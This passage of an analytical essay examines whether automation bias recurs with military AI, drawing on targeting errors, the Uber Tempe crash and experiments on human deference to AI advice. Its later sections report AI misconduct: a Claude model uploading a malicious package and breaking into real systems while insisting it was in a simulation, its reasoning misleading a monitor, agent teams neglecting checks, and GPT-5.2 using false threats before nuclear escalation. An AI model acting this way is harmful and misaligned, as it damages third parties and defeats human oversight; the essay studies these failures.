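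The full findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but an official said the failures went back years and needed further examination. In September, experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, one of them on the school, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026).

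### A list that can wait

Some targets leave very little time. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and the crew of an aircraft overhead may have no second chance at it. But the naval base at Minab could not move, and the United States chose the day the war began, so staff could have compared the base with recent satellite images beforehand. Even if a delay risked losing surprise, commanders could have left one doubtful site off the first day's list without holding up the other thousand.

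Later events in the war also suggest that US forces had time. According to O'Connor, Cooper told the White House in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

If the officers' account of Lavender is right, twenty analysts dividing the list and spending ten minutes on each name could have reviewed all 37,000 in about eight weeks of ordinary working hours. The people listed move around, so some opportunities to strike them would have passed, but commanders could have accepted that for junior fighters.

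The Pentagon had also given up some of its capacity to check targets for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, though some of these officials may have had a stake in defending it.

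### What happens to the time saved

Faster processing could in principle give people much more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in 2026 that, before such software, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose a team has 1,000 minutes and used to spend 97 minutes collecting data and 3 minutes analysing it for each target. New software then makes the collecting ten times faster. The table shows three ways the team could use its 1,000 minutes.

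| Choice | Targets | Minutes collecting data per target | Minutes analysing per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 97 | 3 |
| Keep the number of targets the same | 10 | 9.7 | 90.3 |
| Keep the time for analysis the same | about 79 | 9.7 | 3 |
| Handle ten times as many targets | 100 | 9.7 | 0.3 |

With the same software, an analyst has an hour and a half per target in one case and 18 seconds in another. Cukor's percentages were rough, not measured, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the number of targets rises as fast as the software speeds up collection, and the staff stays the same size, analysts will have less time to judge each target.

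Software could also look for civilians directly. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have caught the error at Minab, because a program can closely compare old and new satellite images and search public sources for every site on a list. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The argument is plausible, and a program that made only these checks could run overnight without slowing anyone down. But Albergotti wrote before the reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. If those reports are correct, commanders might have bypassed another automatic warning too.

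Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in the same article that commanders now use targeting systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, which leaves operators an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each one. He gave no figure, and neither has the Pentagon. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says AI sped up the campaign but stresses that analysts must know when to question it.

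The earlier record gives little support to the claim that AI has already reduced civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven's detection was accurate and people mistook the vehicle for a threat, but they might never have noticed it without Maven.

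Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The table takes Airwars' figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's related article in The Intercept.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
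| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and deaths per strike rose by about a third. The comparison can't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where the earlier, stricter rules for strikes no longer applied. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A first public exception came in February 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars. With so little disclosure, neither advocates nor critics can show from the public record whether the software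 makes strikes safer or more dangerous.

### The rules in late 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is still its 2023 directive. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for review. The directive applies to weapons, whereas Maven mostly recommends targets for weapons that people then launch. The directive permits weapons that select their own targets, although Forecast International and Defense One both write that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Their description matches how the Pentagon says it uses Maven.

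The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever technology they use. A staff with weeks to prepare can feasibly check much more than a Patriot crew with seconds, so a commander who chooses to hurry is not obviously excused by the lack of time.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what Claude could be used for. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" and dropped earlier restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which obliges Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they provide to the department, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the middle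 of the year. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide their models on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on a single AI supplier had made it difficult to replace Claude quickly, and that the department would not rely on a single supplier again.

Neither of the disputed restrictions would have prevented the use of Claude in Maven as officials describe it, because people approved the targets. The dispute was about whether a supplier may forbid weapons that act without human approval, and did not address how long a person must spend before approving a target.

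Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises that no inspector can verify.

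People also controlled that decision during the false alarms of June 1980, but they could compare the false missile counts with data directly from the sensors. The American promise covers "informing" the president as well as carrying out the order. But an officer who approves an AI summary of the warning data would arguably satisfy it, even with no other source to check the summary against.

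## Tests of whether the old failures recur with AI

An officer who approves a strike on the strength of an AI summary is in a similar position to the Patriot crew that fired on British Tornado. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes this comparison and expects machine learning to produce misidentifications of its own, because a battlefield varies more than the data used to train the software. The comparison is easier to test as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

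1. The earlier failures happened because people could not check the machine within the decision window.
2. AI advice does not by itself make checking faster.
3. The same failures should therefore recur when people act on AI advice in a short window.

The claim that people could not check in time holds in the Tornado case, where the crew had a minute at most and poor communications, but not in several others. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available on a console in front of the officer who passed on the false report of a descent. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes. The planners of the strike that hit the school at Minab were working towards a date their own side had chosen. It would be more accurate to say that people did not check in the time they had. The argument then also covers slower work, such as compiling target lists, but no longer shows that a short window caused the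 failures.

Sceptics mostly dispute the claim about AI advice. They argue that AI is more accurate than the older machines and so needs less checking. They also argue that it can weigh context that fixed rules miss, explain its advice, and flag uncertainty in that advice or give people more time to decide.

### Fewer errors and fewer checks

Greater accuracy helps, but people tend to check a reliable machine less. Suppose a system handles $N$ cases and gets a share $e$ of them wrong, and people catch a share $c$ of its errors. Then

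$$\text{errors that get through} = N\,e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose a new system makes a tenth as many errors as the old one, but its steadiness lowers the share people catch from four-fifths to a third. Steadiness made roughly that much difference in the flight-simulator experiment of 1993. The number of errors that get through would then fall to a third of what it was, rather than a tenth. If the organisation also used the system to handle ten times as many cases, more than three times as many errors would get through as before.

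### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is useful evidence because investigators could reconstruct how the software classified her from one fraction of a second to the next. The account below follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report.

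The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so its new prediction did not account for the object's previous movement across the road.

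| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
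| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the driver got no alert when it began. When it ended, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard only to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

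The delay probably made the crash much worse. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Brakes take a moment to work, so the car might still have hit her, but at perhaps half the speed.

The driver, whose job was to monitor the software, was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months earlier. Uber could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians. That system might have provided an independent check, but it switched off whenever Uber's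 software was driving.

Much of this resembles the older cases. The software was brittle, its designers had accepted more missed hazards to get fewer false alarms, and the person supervising it had little to do until the last moment. But the street was lit, and a driver watching the road would probably have had several seconds to react, so a check was possible, as it was on the Vincennes, though nobody made one in either case.

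The crash is also relevant to the reply that AI can flag its own doubts. The label changed repeatedly for about four seconds, a clear sign of trouble, but the software did not slow the car or warn the driver. A measure of doubt is useful only if it changes what the machine does or warns somebody in time. In this crash, the rules for using the classifier's labels were more at fault than the classifier itself.

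Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash. It also put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention as they worked. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This comparison is a weak test because engineers had studied the crash in detail before changing the software.

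### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied aircraft identification, the task that went wrong on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries. They asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They answered, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and was randomly correct or incorrect.

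Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, they changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time. People with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice, at an estimated 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those who knew least and 16 per cent for those who knew most.

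About half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to advice. A trained crew should have less reason to do so.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were also young and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong in an easier round, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the others. Cadets were better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly during practice against 52 per cent for the others, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers allowed for this.

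This is the best evidence here that military training might reduce automation bias, but it is far from conclusive. The cadets took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar. The cadets were also volunteers earning a small course bonus, and their wrong answers hurt nobody.

Two of the paper's other claims need correcting. It reports that both groups refused correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the number of trials used to calculate that figure matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it apparently includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. The paper also says that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. In fact, the crew had to make that identification themselves.

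Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, which the researchers interpret as well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory, testing is usually some evidence of reliability, but in the experiment the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others, and the cadets had no way to find out. The watch on USS Gettysburg also relied on equipment without knowing its condition that night.

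### More time, higher stakes and explanations

People sometimes rely less on a machine when they have less time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medical staff, describes earlier research in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time to decide. People in a hurry may stick with their first answer, which helps only if that answer is better than the AI's.

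In another experiment in the same study, people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice before giving their own first answer rather than after. This is a partial exception to the premise that AI does not save time. But some of the time saved may come from skipping an independent judgement, which leaves the person with nothing to compare the advice with. Horowitz and Kahn's participants always answered first, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification before forming its own view, so their experiment may understate how readily such a crew would follow the computer.

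In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer, but they also tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong. The researchers describe this greater deference as a trend, so it is not firm evidence that high stakes make people worse at checking. It does suggest that extra time is not enough if people spend it on the AI's answer instead of the underlying evidence.

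*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a large language model help people spot bad advice. People relied on the AI more when it gave an explanation, but much of the increase came in cases where its prediction was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They also took much longer to respond to the most persuasive explanations, even excluding the time the text took to appear, and an air-defence crew could not spare that time.

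The reply that AI can give people more time has more support when only a machine is in danger. Brookings describes a proposal by Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, for what he calls "tactical patience". An uncrewed vehicle would hold fire and move closer to a suspected threat to identify it better, at the risk of being destroyed. Crews of ships and Patriot batteries have people to protect and often cannot wait.

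### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could also advise leaders in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models acted more aggressively than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

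In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then separately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

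The deadline was a number of turns, so it didn't reduce the time the model had to work out each move. It changed the situation described in the prompt, so that waiting now meant certain defeat. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in the model's behavior. The result is still relevant to using models as advisers, because a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests may recommend something drastic in a crisis, when people have the least time to question it.

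*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with far more data. The researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI, which sells AI tools to armed forces. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, expanded them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and the wording, and put each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

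GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached at least tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, but hardly ever recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Payne's models played to win over many turns against an opponent that also escalated, while Jensen's models chose once from five options. Neither rate is a fixed property of the model or predicts what it would advise through a particular military's software. The studies also did not test whether an official would follow the advice, and developers have since released newer models.

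Jensen and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so part of the variation comes from the method. But an officer who asks only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

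Software could use this instability as a warning by asking the model the same question several times and alerting the user when the answers differ. Repeating the question takes a computer little time, but this check would miss errors that a model makes consistently. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Teams of agents that check less

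Developers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which could then check one another at machine speed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make it catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

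The agents could not both stay within budget and treat every patient with sepsis. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The budget covered treatment for 14 people, so an agent that kept to it would leave at least half the sepsis cases untreated. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Programs written by teams of agents usually missed more sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do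 on another.

On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Statistically controlling for these three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the gap. The agents tended to stick to their own assignments, as people do when everyone assumes that somebody else is responsible. On the news task, however, the three behaviours accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

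Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, just as working with a partner had not reduced automation bias among Skitka's students. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any part of it. The Navy found something close to this lacking on Gettysburg, where several people had relevant information but none stopped the launch in time.

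The agents had no tight deadlines, so this is evidence that checking can fail without time pressure. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers tested only Claude models. Even so, a commander can't assume that adding agents to a system adds checks.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 1979 NORAD's staff briefly mistook a simulated attack for a real one. Some AI models have made the opposite mistake, taking real systems for simulated ones. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while it was testing their hacking skills. Each test asked the model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

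In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords or keys that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

The model made this error in test runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, far longer than any air-defence engagement, and it could have stopped at any point. The incidents therefore don't support the argument that old failures will recur because time is short, but they count against the hope that an AI system with plenty of time and information will correct its own mistakes.

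These findings also complicate the argument that AI can weigh context. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. In the original run, the model had more context but interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue its task. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

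Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It now says it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

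The company also thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended. NORAD reached a similar conclusion after 1979 and moved its software tests to a separate facility. Isolating tests from real systems is a safeguard that does not depend on a person or a model telling the two apart in time.

### Copies of one model

Older machines could make the same mistake together, as two Patriot batteries did in 2003. AI broadens the problem because copies of one model can analyse the images, recommend the target and review the recommendation. Officials may then mistake the copies' agreement for three independent opinions.

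Let $s$ be the chance that something in a case misleads every copy, and $q$ the chance that a copy errs by itself in the remaining cases. The chance that all $n$ copies are wrong is then

$$P(\text{all wrong}) = s + (1-s)\,q^n$$

Suppose each copy of a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and half of those errors come from a cause that affects every copy. Three copies will then all be wrong in about 5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. Adding more copies barely helps, because it makes independent errors less likely to coincide but doesn't reduce the errors from the shared cause.

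Nobody has measured $s$ for military systems, but shared errors do occur. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's. The runs did not communicate, so none could have copied the mistake from another. In Jensen's tests, by contrast, the same model often contradicted itself. Disagreement between copies is therefore a good reason to stop and check, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

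### Inputs built to deceive

Armed forces have long used decoys, jamming and chaff to fool sensors, and machine learning gives them another way to do it. Someone who can experiment with a model can find small changes to an image that make the model mislabel it, even though a person would see little difference. An enemy who obtained a copy of the software could search for such changes in advance and use them against every unit running the same version.

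An enemy's past behaviour can also mislead a language model. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 spent many turns threatening stronger action than it took. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that repeated false threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it gave this danger too little weight and predicted only a threat.

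It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 planned the deception from the start. Human leaders fall for similar tricks. The evidence for such attacks on AI comes mostly from laboratories and games, not combat. It still weakens the reply based on accuracy, because an accuracy rate measured on ordinary data does not apply when an opponent chooses the data. Brookings recommends having testers play the enemy and attack the software before anyone uses it.

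### Persuasive but wrong explanations

On the Vincennes, a petty officer argued for the mistaken conclusion. A language model, unlike a Patriot display, can immediately produce a fluent argument for its own mistake and tailor it to whoever asks. In the game that Gemini misread, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation's random accident rule then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

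Such explanations can also mislead software that checks other software. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its past incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into classifying the systems as simulated and the actions as harmless. Other safeguards, including filters that block hacking, would have stopped it.

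An AI's explanation of its advice is most useful when it points to something a person can check, such as a second radar track or a recent photograph. A targeting staff with a day to spare can look at the photograph, but an air-defence crew with ten seconds may only have time to read the explanation, and would then rely on the AI for both the advice and the reasons to believe it.
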